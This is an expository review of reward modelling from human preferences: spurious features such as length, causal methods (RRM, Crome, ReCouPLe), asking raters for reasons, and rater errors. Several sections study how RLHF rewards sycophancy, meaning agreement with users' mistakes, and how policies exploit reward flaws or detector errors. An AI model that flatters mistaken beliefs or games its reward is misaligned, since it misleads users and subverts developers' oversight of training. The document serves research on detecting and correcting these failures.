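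A developer must already suspect length to build comparisons that cross it with correctness. The usual defence is that the common correlates are well known and account for much of the problem. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they compared RRM with ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the influence of length. Policies trained on each reward had length-adjusted win rates of 33 per cent with the ordinary model, 48 with ODIN and 52 with RRM. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM. Removing the influence of length alone thus brought most of the improvement, at least on tests of general chat.

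The alternatives require the developer to know different things. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious features, such as RRM, from methods that strengthen the influence of causal ones, such as Crome. Crome still requires someone to name the causal features, but these are fewer and easier to list than the spurious ones.

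Srivastava and colleagues support this with a theorem. In an idealised model, the error depends mainly on the number of causal features and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of spurious ones. Going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 would raise that part of the error by about 40 per cent. But the theorem assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one. Their own discussion of length and clarity contradicts the second assumption.

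Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, go further and argue that a learner can recover the non-spurious factors from data even without a stand-in for the spurious ones. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about how the text was generated, which a developer can't easily check. ReQueST needs no list of features, because its search for high predicted reward leads to whatever the reward model scores too highly.

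### Who supplies the answers?

A controlled pair shows what raters want only if raters judge it, as they do in ReQueST and in the proposal of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. RRM's rule instead labels pairs without asking raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that it assumes every feature independent of the prompt is spurious. Under the rule, a polite off-topic response ties with an abusive off-topic one. The rule also assumes that a losing response was still acceptable, so dangerous instructions that answer the prompt would beat a harmless reply to something else.

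RRM performs about as well without the ties. Removing them lowered its length-adjusted win rate from 52.5 to 51.7 per cent and slightly raised its MT-Bench score. Developers who distrust the tie labels can therefore drop them, but the method still depends on the assumption about acceptable losers.

With Crome, a language model decides which qualities matter and which rewrite is better, so the learned reward may reflect that model's standards. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, in that role. Crome still averaged 85.2 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5 for RRM and 80.6 for the ordinary reward model, so the gains don't depend on having the strongest editor. A developer could check whether human raters would give the same labels by showing them a random sample of the artificial pairs. In the two-by-two example, a rule that length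 never matters would have labelled the two correct answers a tie, although raters prefer the longer one 62 per cent of the time.

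## Does it help to ask raters for reasons or relevant features?

Asking raters why they prefer one trajectory can correct causal confusion that more comparisons would leave in place, because raters can name the feature that mattered. In simulations, rewards learned with reasons were usually more accurate than those learned from comparisons alone when researchers reversed the spurious correlation. But most of those reasons came from simulated raters, which always had access to the true reasons for their choices.

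### What a single choice leaves out

An answer with two options carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a rater chooses between two recordings of a car that differ in seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The choice shows which recording the rater prefers, but not which feature determined the preference. Even if every answer gave a full bit, finding that feature would take at least three comparisons, and the developer would need recordings in which the features vary separately. A rater who names the feature gives up to 2.8 bits in one answer.

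Asking raters for reasons adds the most when two features always vary together. If every large box is red and every small box is blue, raters' choices can't show whether size or colour matters. The answer "because it's larger" identifies size, provided the learner knows which of its inputs "larger" refers to.

### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? The learner has a list of features that people can understand, and it models the answer as

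$$P(f \mid Q, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i |\Delta_i|}}.$$

Here $\theta_f$ is the weight on feature $f$, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people name the feature that contributed most. The features must be scored so that higher values are better, because a negative weight would make an important feature less likely to be named.

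Suppose the toy boxes differ by one unit in size and one unit in redness, and $\beta$ is 2.5, a value from the researchers' simulations. A rater who cares only about size names size 92 per cent of the time, and one who cares only about colour names it 8 per cent of the time. If the learner considers both kinds of rater equally likely, the answer gives it 0.61 bits of information about which kind it has, while the choice between the boxes gives it none.

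In simulations with seven driving features and up to 40 queries, adding the feature question made the learned reward significantly more accurate. Ten students then answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it about how they wanted a car to drive. In new situations, they preferred the behaviour learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. Feature questions therefore improved the reward for the same number of queries, but each query that included one required two answers.

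In a pilot study, people also made fewer mistakes in the comparisons when a feature question followed. By the fitted noise levels, they would choose correctly between trajectories one point apart 83 per cent of the time without the feature question and 99.6 per cent with it. Thinking about features may have helped, but the algorithm had also chosen pairs that were easier to judge because they differed in only a few features.

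### Asking for a weight

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask for a feature's weight instead of its name. They observe that a hand-written reward is reliable only in the environment where its designer tested it. In their example, Alice sets up an agent to book flights, penalises price and stopovers, and sees it pick the right flight. She doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights until the agent buys one.

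A feature query fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set the remaining one or few so that the agent behaves as well as possible. The learner picks the free weights and the fixed values by information gain. If a query gives stopovers a weight of zero, for example, Alice may have to choose between two inferior flights and so reveal how much she dislikes flying overnight. The learner then updates its belief with

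$$P(w \mid r) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_w}[r(\tau)]},$$

where $w$ is the reward Alice settles on, $\pi_w$ is the policy it produces, and $r$ is a candidate for her true reward. A candidate gains probability if it values the resulting behaviour more highly than the behaviour other settings would have produced.

This update uses only the behaviour, so it can't separate features that always occur together. With the toy boxes, each setting would have the same probability under a size reward as under a colour reward. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that they can't infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment.

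The experiments used simulated designers, 20 queries and 100 new test environments. After as few as five queries, choosing from small sets of rewards produced better behaviour than standard inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from all possible rewards. Feature queries worked even when the true reward had hundreds of interactions between features. But when the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward had no interactions, it became confident in a reward that performed badly.

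### Using what raters leave out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what raters don't mention. They ask raters which of two examples is better overall, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered. Half of the training loss comes from the overall choice and half from the choices on single features. They treat any feature the rater didn't mention as irrelevant, so they swap its values between the two examples and keep the label.

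If a rater prefers the large red box to the small blue one "because it's large", swapping the colors produces a new pair in which the large blue box is labeled as better than the small red one. The original data lacked this comparison, but the new label is inferred, whereas in a controlled pair it would come from a rater. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the rater mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination gives 31 new labeled pairs from a single answer.

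The inference can be wrong even when the reason is true. Suppose the feature the rater names adds 2 points to the winner's lead, and three unmentioned features add 1 point each. Swapping all three turns a 5-point lead into a 1-point deficit, so the new label is false. The six possible swaps of one or two features leave the label correct, but training on all the combinations still pushes the weights on the unmentioned features towards zero, because each feature now favours the loser as often as the winner. The method is therefore best suited to raters who care about few features. In simulations with six mushroom features, Peng and colleagues found the largest improvement when only one feature mattered.

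They also used real descriptions of flight preferences, such as "american or delta prefered" (sic), which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. The method still learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than comparisons alone required. They did not add a spurious correlate to either task, so the results show that the method speeds up learning, but not that it reduces causal confusion.

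All three methods need a list of features. Shi and Knox propose building this list by repeatedly asking why each goal matters, so that "avoid traffic" leads to "minimize time" (*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, 2026). They then use a causal diagram to choose which outcomes to reward, assuming that people can work out the causal links.

### Attaching reasons to a neural reward

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues developed, uses ordinary sentences and needs no feature list. A frozen language model, T5, turns the task description into a list of numbers $t$ and the rater's reason into another list, $\psi$. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a list of the same length, $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is the product $\phi(\tau)\cdot t$. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's list into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

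$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel, \qquad r = \underbrace{\phi_\parallel\cdot t}_{r_\parallel} + \underbrace{\phi_\perp\cdot t}_{r_\perp}.$$

If the rater prefers trajectory A to B, the main version of the method minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\parallel(A)-r_\parallel(B)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2,$$

plus a penalty that stops the whole reward from collapsing into $r_\parallel$. The first term requires the reason to explain the choice, and the second prevents anything else from explaining it. A looser version only asks that the lead in $r_\parallel$ exceed the lead in $r_\perp$, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It is meant for data in which the stated reason is one of several things that differ.

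Suppose the large red box leads by 1.6 points in total, and the reason is "the box is larger". The encoder could produce that lead in several ways:

| What the encoder does | Ordinary loss | Reason loss | Squared gap in $r_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts size along the reason | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Puts colour at right angles to the reason | 0.18 | 0.69 | 2.56 |
| Puts colour along the reason | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

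The losses rule out the second encoder but not the third. The encoder starts with no link between "larger" and any particular inputs, so if the larger box is always red, it can learn to link "larger" to red.

Hwang and colleagues avoid this by training on several tasks at once. In their simulations, a robot arm must pick, pull, place or push the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. An ordinary reward model can still rely on colour by storing it in a direction that favours red under one task description and blue under another. Colour stored along the direction for the shared reason would probably count the same way in every task, since all the descriptions mention "the larger cube", so it would fail in half of them, while size works in all of them. The encoder could still recognise the task from the scene and use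 a different colour rule for each, so the shortcut is harder but not impossible. The reason therefore helps the learner use variation across tasks, but these experiments don't show that it would work in a single task where the features always vary together.

### Results with the colours swapped

A simulated rater compared 1,000 pairs per task, always preferred the larger cube and always gave the same reason. The researchers then tested each reward model with the colours swapped. They ran the experiment with exact positions, sizes and colours as inputs, and again with camera images and 500 pairs per task. The table averages their accuracies over tasks, in per cent:

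| Method | Exact inputs, two tasks | Exact inputs, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 68.5 | 80.6 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Comparisons, tasks pooled | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reasons as an extra score | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, main version | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

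Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the ordinary image models often followed colour. On the pulling task, the model trained on that task alone was right only 5 per cent of the time. The third row is a baseline adapted from Peng and colleagues. It trains the model to score the preferred trajectory higher along the reason, but doesn't stop the rest of the reward from depending on colour.

ReCouPLe's advantage is large with images and with two tasks, but it nearly disappears with exact inputs and four tasks, because pooling the tasks already provides much of the variation that separates size from colour. The second term of the loss, which is meant to prevent other explanations, also seems essential. Without it, accuracy in the two-task experiment with exact inputs fell from 87 to 73 per cent, close to the result for pooled comparisons.

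In another test, the background colour matched the preference and the simulated rater gave varied reasons, such as "pushes puck closer to goal". When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the looser version of ReCouPLe ranked 79 and 90 per cent of pairs correctly on the two tasks, compared with 37 and 23 per cent for pooled comparisons. On a new task with no training comparisons, the two versions of ReCouPLe scored 66 and 63 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for pooled comparisons. These figures are averages over three runs.

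### Remarks about one trajectory

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches one trajectory and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove", instead of comparing trajectories. The learner adds the remark's vector, $\psi$, to the trajectory's vector, $\phi$, to represent an imagined improvement, and trains the reward to score $\phi+\psi$ above $\phi$. It also trains the reward to score this improvement above those that other remarks would have produced, on the assumption that people mention what matters most to them.

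The learner must first work out what the remarks mean, using pairs of trajectories and descriptions of how they differ. These descriptions don't depend on anyone's preferences, so the same data can serve many users. But if the faster trajectory in each pair were always the higher one too, the learner couldn't tell "faster" from "higher". In simulation, the learned representation matched the described difference in 83 to 85 per cent of unseen cases.

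In studies with a real robot arm picking up a spoon, ten people per study rated the behaviour learned from language feedback 23.9 per cent higher than behaviour learned from comparisons, and the language method was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. Choosing trajectories by information gain rather than at random raised the scores by a further 8.3 per cent. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) similarly combine language feedback with active querying, and use a large language model to represent the belief about a user's preferences.

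### What if the stated reason is wrong?

Raters may not know why they chose an answer, or may give the reason that sounds best. A rater might prefer a chatbot's answer because it is long but say that it is more accurate. A developer may well want to reward accuracy anyway, so the mistaken reason could be a better guide than the choice to what the rater would endorse. But the data still labels the long answer as more accurate, and an encoder that has to learn the meaning of "accurate" from such data could learn that it means "long".

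Occasional mistakes do much less harm than consistent ones. In the toy-box calculation, a rater who judges by size but always says "because it's red" would lead the learner to assign the colour reward a probability of 92 per cent after one answer and 99.3 per cent after two. Further reasons from the same rater would only raise that probability.

| Study | Who gave the reasons | Imperfect reasons tested |
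|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Simulated raters, ten students | Random errors, skipped questions |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Simulated designers | Random errors |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated raters, people given a reward to apply | Vague or incomplete descriptions |
| Hirota and colleagues | Simulated users, people with their own preferences | Random choice of remark, natural speech |
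| Hwang and colleagues | Simulated raters | Paraphrases, missing reasons, secondary reasons |

None of these experiments tested consistently false reasons. Basu and colleagues came closest when they varied the simulated feature answers from perfect to random. As the answers got worse, the results fell from those of a perfect rater to those of comparisons alone, so random reasons wasted effort but did little damage. But the comparisons in that test contained no errors, which may have limited the harm. Letting simulated raters skip questions they were unsure about also helped. For one true reward, it raised the probability the learner gave to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8.

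Hwang and colleagues found that using 16 phrasings of the same reason slightly improved the main version of ReCouPLe. Their varied reasons also included secondary factors, so they are a fair test of incomplete explanations. But no reason cited an irrelevant background colour as the cause, and the researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, people described rewards that the researchers had assigned to them, so the experiments don't test whether people understand their own preferences. The studies of driving and of the spoon do involve people's own preferences, and their results suggest that such reports are accurate enough to be useful, at least where no strong correlate misleads the rater.

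To test raters' reasons directly, researchers could ask for them and then show the raters pairs that differ only in the feature they named. If raters cite accuracy but their choices change only with length, the reasons they gave are false.

### Is a reason worth the time?

Hwang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons in the two-task experiment with exact inputs, and separately the share that came with a reason. These are the average accuracies with swapped colours, using the main version of ReCouPLe wherever there are reasons:

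| Comparisons per task | No reasons (%) | Reasons for a quarter (%) | Reasons for all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62.0 | – | 74.0 |
| 500 | 69.4 | – | 83.4 |
| 1,000 | 71.0 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| 2,000 | 73.0 | – | 91.7 |

Two hundred comparisons with reasons did about as well as 2,000 without. At that level of accuracy, giving a reason would save time if it took less time than nine comparisons, or about 45 seconds at five seconds per comparison. Most of the benefit came from the first quarter of the reasons. But every reason in this experiment was the same sentence, which a real rater could have given once as a general rule, so the table is probably a poor guide to how many reasons a task with varied preferences would need.

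The effect on people's time is less clear. Peng and colleagues assigned 12 people to each type of question. People who compared single features as well as mushrooms took significantly longer than people who compared only mushrooms. People who also described what mattered had the most to do, but they did not take significantly longer than the mushroom-only group. With groups this small, differences between the people could explain the result.

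The time saved in the spoon study may come partly from watching one trajectory instead of two, so it doesn't show how long it takes to give a reason. The percentage of time a reason adds should depend on how long the comparison takes. Typing a sentence could multiply the time a rater spends on a pair of two-second clips, but would add little for someone who has just read two long chatbot answers.

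## Which errors remain even with well-chosen comparisons?

Well-chosen comparisons can reveal what causes raters' choices, but not whether those choices are good. If raters reward a chatbot for flattery, length or a confident tone, that feature does cause their choices, and a reward model that favours it has learned their preferences correctly. Other errors remain when the reward model lacks an input that the raters could see or can't combine its inputs in the right way, or when raters make mistakes or pursue different aims.

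### When raters reward the wrong thing

Suppose raters give a response 1 point for being accurate and 1.2 points for agreeing with the user. When the user is right, an accurate response also agrees, so it leads an inaccurate one by 2.2 points and wins 90 per cent of the time. From these comparisons alone, the learner can't tell how much of the lead comes from accuracy and how much from agreement. It can work out both weights if the data also include questions from users who are wrong, where the inaccurate response agrees with the user, leads by 0.2 points and wins 55 per cent of the time. The data then cover every case that matters, but the learned reward still favours agreeing with a mistake over correcting it, because the raters do.

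More answers from the same raters would only make the two weights more precise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for unlimited data. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response and average the log-odds of the raters' choices:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right].$$

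If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when $B$ is positive. $B$ can be negative even when most answers favour agreement. For example, if the agreeing response wins 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, $B$ is about −0.09, and the learned reward is higher on average for correction.

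Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. When developers maximise reward minus a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If agreeing responses start with a 20 per cent share, each scores 0.2 points higher than every correction, and $\beta$ is 10, their share rises to 65 per cent.

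Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment didn't measure the raters' preferences, so either those preferences or causal confusion could have caused the higher scores for agreement.

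### Telling raters' tastes from the reward model's mistakes

Comparing people's judgements of a controlled pair with the reward model's scores can distinguish these two causes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model exaggerate one feature of a response at a time, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The preferences of four reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15 per cent of pairs for list formatting, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from the raters, while much of the preference for jargon and vagueness came from the reward models.

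The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature always lost:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Retraining brought the models' preferences closer to people's on the features the models had scored wrongly, but moved them further from people's on lists, where the two had roughly matched. The models had also favored flattery slightly less than people did, so training against it widened that gap. A developer who thinks people like lists too much may want the models to disagree with them, but then can't use agreement with raters to measure success.

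Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable responses in three existing datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test examples. The table shows how often the more agreeable response won minus how often the less agreeable one won, in percentage points.

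| Dataset | All claims | Accurate factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When a user's factual claim is accurate, raters are right to prefer agreement. A reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement is good in general, which would be ordinary causal confusion. Comparisons in which the user is mistaken could correct this. But such comparisons would reinforce the error for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena, because voters preferred responses that validated the user. The Chatbot Arena pairs weren't controlled, so the more agreeable responses may have won partly for other reasons.

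The differences between datasets suggest that the choice of raters and instructions matters. Chatbot Arena records votes by users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. If so, having other people rate the answers would reduce the bias, but nobody has tested this in their framework. They also derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, which would be 0.2 points in the earlier example. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

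A suspicious feature, such as response length, isn't necessarily worthless. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the winning responses in its data are only slightly longer on average. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, annotators tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. A reward model trained only on moderate differences could extrapolate that longer is always better, much as the feeding robot extrapolated past the mouth, and wider coverage would correct that. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of reducing length's influence more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

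Hiring more raters reduces errors that are independent and cancel on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that a persistent shift in one direction, for instance from stressful working conditions, would remain after averaging, but they have no data on how large such shifts are. Shared conditions would also make extra raters less useful by correlating their errors. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 raters is only about as precise as that of 10 independent raters.

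### An input the reward model lacks

Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, although the preference labels still depended on it. The model received the spoon's position, but not whether the food stayed on the spoon or reached the mouth. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 97.3 per cent when the reward model received every causal feature. The 97.3 per cent figure is far above the 60.3 per cent of the main experiment, so the signed-distance error must have done much less harm in these runs.

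A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 per cent of attempts with the same restricted view. The simulator calculates the true reward from everything that happens, so the policy loses reward when food falls and can learn to carry the spoon steadily without seeing the food. The learned reward can't provide this penalty because it scores behaviour only from the restricted view.

More comparisons cannot correct an error caused by information missing from the reward model's inputs. Suppose two recordings contain the same movements, but food falls in only one of them. If the inputs don't record the food, they are identical for both recordings, so the model gives both the same score. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts even odds whatever the model's weights are, no matter how often the rater chooses the recording in which no food falls.

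The model can only use visible features that happen to accompany spilling. In this experiment it put weight on a joint angle and two of the arm's commands, none of which affected the true reward, and gave too much weight to the spoon's distance from the mouth. Wider coverage could break the accidental correlations, but the corrected reward would still give the robot no reason to avoid spilling.

A missing input may be easier to notice than the errors in earlier experiments, because it shows up even on the reward model's own training data. On that data, the EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with full information, which correspond to correlations of about 0.06 and 0.95. If raters agree with one another but the model still can't fit their answers well, that would be a sign that an input is missing.

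### A feature the network fails to assemble

In the Itch Scratching task, the policy didn't learn to scratch even when the reward model had all the information it needed. Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, larger networks, error-free labels and inputs without distractors, but none of these solved the problem. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input called "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch.

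Scratching is difficult to reward correctly because a scratch has to meet the conditions on position, movement and force all at once. Suppose each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, and a scratch earns 1 point. The best-fitting reward that simply adds up the conditions gives a quarter of a point for each one met. A robot that rests its tool gently on the itch and never moves it meets two of the three conditions at every step, so it collects two thirds of the available bonus without ever scratching. The arm-turning policy in the main experiment did something similar. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network relied on simple patterns that involved a few inputs and held throughout a trajectory.

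Unlike a missing input, this problem might be fixed by asking better questions. The recordings may contain few near misses, in which exactly one condition fails. Labels on whole trajectories also don't show when a scratch happened. Asking raters whether the robot is scratching in a short clip would provide labels for training a scratch detector, and the reward model could use the detector's output as an input. Tien and colleagues didn't need to do this because they could calculate the feature in the simulator, so it remains unclear how well a learned detector would work.

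### Mistakes in the answers

To study unreliable raters, Tien and colleagues changed the simulated answers in four ways, one at a time:

| Type of error | What the simulated rater does | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so mistakes occur mainly on close pairs | Clearer pairs or repeated questions |
| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier events, by 1 per cent per step | Shorter clips |
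| Skipping | Declines to compare two trajectories that are both poor | Requiring an answer, or asking what went wrong |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time at random | Repeated questions, or a model that allows for slips |

With stochastic or skipping raters, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, at least matching that with a perfect rater, but the policies performed far worse. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than models trained on less data that reached only 98.5 per cent.

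The four errors differ in how much additional data can help. Random slips preserve the order of preference: a trajectory that should win 95 per cent of the time still wins 86 per cent of the time if one answer in ten is reversed. A myopic rater consistently gives an event 100 steps before the end only 37 per cent of the weight of the final one, so further answers repeat the distortion. Skipping leaves a gap in coverage because the learner gets no data on which of two failures is worse.

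The stochastic result is surprising because that rater mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs and followed the same formula that the learner assumed. With unlimited, varied data, a sufficiently flexible model should recover the true reward from such answers. But in one test a larger dataset seemed to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels barely changed. Perhaps many rewards fit the narrow data almost equally well, and a few wrong labels were enough to change which one the network learned.

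The EPIC distances in the feeding task are consistent with this. The reward learned from stochastic answers was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited (0.164 against 0.130). The larger reward network showed the same reversal, though the differences here are small and come from only three runs.

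### Raters with different aims

Even with careful raters, a reward model can learn the wrong preferences if the raters' aims determine which prompts they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and also like technical answers. A model trained on their choices may learn to reward jargon in answers to specialised questions, although other people asking the same questions would want plain language. This link between raters' aims and their prompts violates the unconfoundedness assumption, and varying only the responses would not remove it.

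Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the problem with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness and answers to provocative prompts by harmlessness. An earlier group had added artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the type of prompt matched the rater's aim. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each aim.

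They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the rater's aim as a label. The basic model treated the label as one more input. The two-headed model built one shared representation of the text and used a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model also had a second network that tried to guess the aim from the shared representation, and training penalised representations that made the guess easy. This table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, averaged over five runs:

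| Training prompts that match the rater's aim (%) | Basic (%) | Two-headed (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 50 (random prompts) | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |

When aim and prompt type coincided completely, all three models did little better than guessing, and the more elaborate designs had no advantage without mismatched prompts to learn from. With only a tenth of the prompts mismatched, the adversarial model gained 5.4 points, about half of its total improvement. Developers could get that share of mismatched prompts by assigning a fifth of the prompts to raters at random, since half of those would match by chance.

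The adversarial model's accuracy on matched cases fell from 68.4 to 66.3 per cent as the prompts became random, so a developer who tested only on those cases would think that random assignment did harm.

Random assignment also doesn't solve the harder problem that developers seldom know a rater's aim. Raters' reasons or information about their background could reveal it. If developers don't know raters' aims, a single reward has to average over people who want different things, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that the result may suit some groups badly.

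### Finding out which error is present

Changing the questions can correct some of these errors, but can only expose others. A developer could use the following tests to tell them apart:

| Test | Result that indicates a problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters controlled pairs whose better member is known independently | Raters consistently choose the worse one | Different raters or instructions, or a penalty on the feature |
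| Show raters two trajectories with the same inputs to the reward model | Raters consistently prefer one | An additional input |
| Add a hand-labelled feature to the inputs | The policy improves sharply | Questions about that feature, near-miss comparisons or a different model |
| Repeat a question to the same rater | The answers vary | More answers per question, or clearer pairs |
| Give the same pairs to raters with different aims | The groups disagree | Random assignment of prompts, and a reward that takes the aim into account |

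The first test is the hardest to apply because it requires a standard other than the raters' own opinion. Developers can check whether a chatbot was right to correct a user's arithmetic, but they can compare ratings of a condolence letter's tone or an essay's length only with other people's judgements, and those people may share the raters' tastes.
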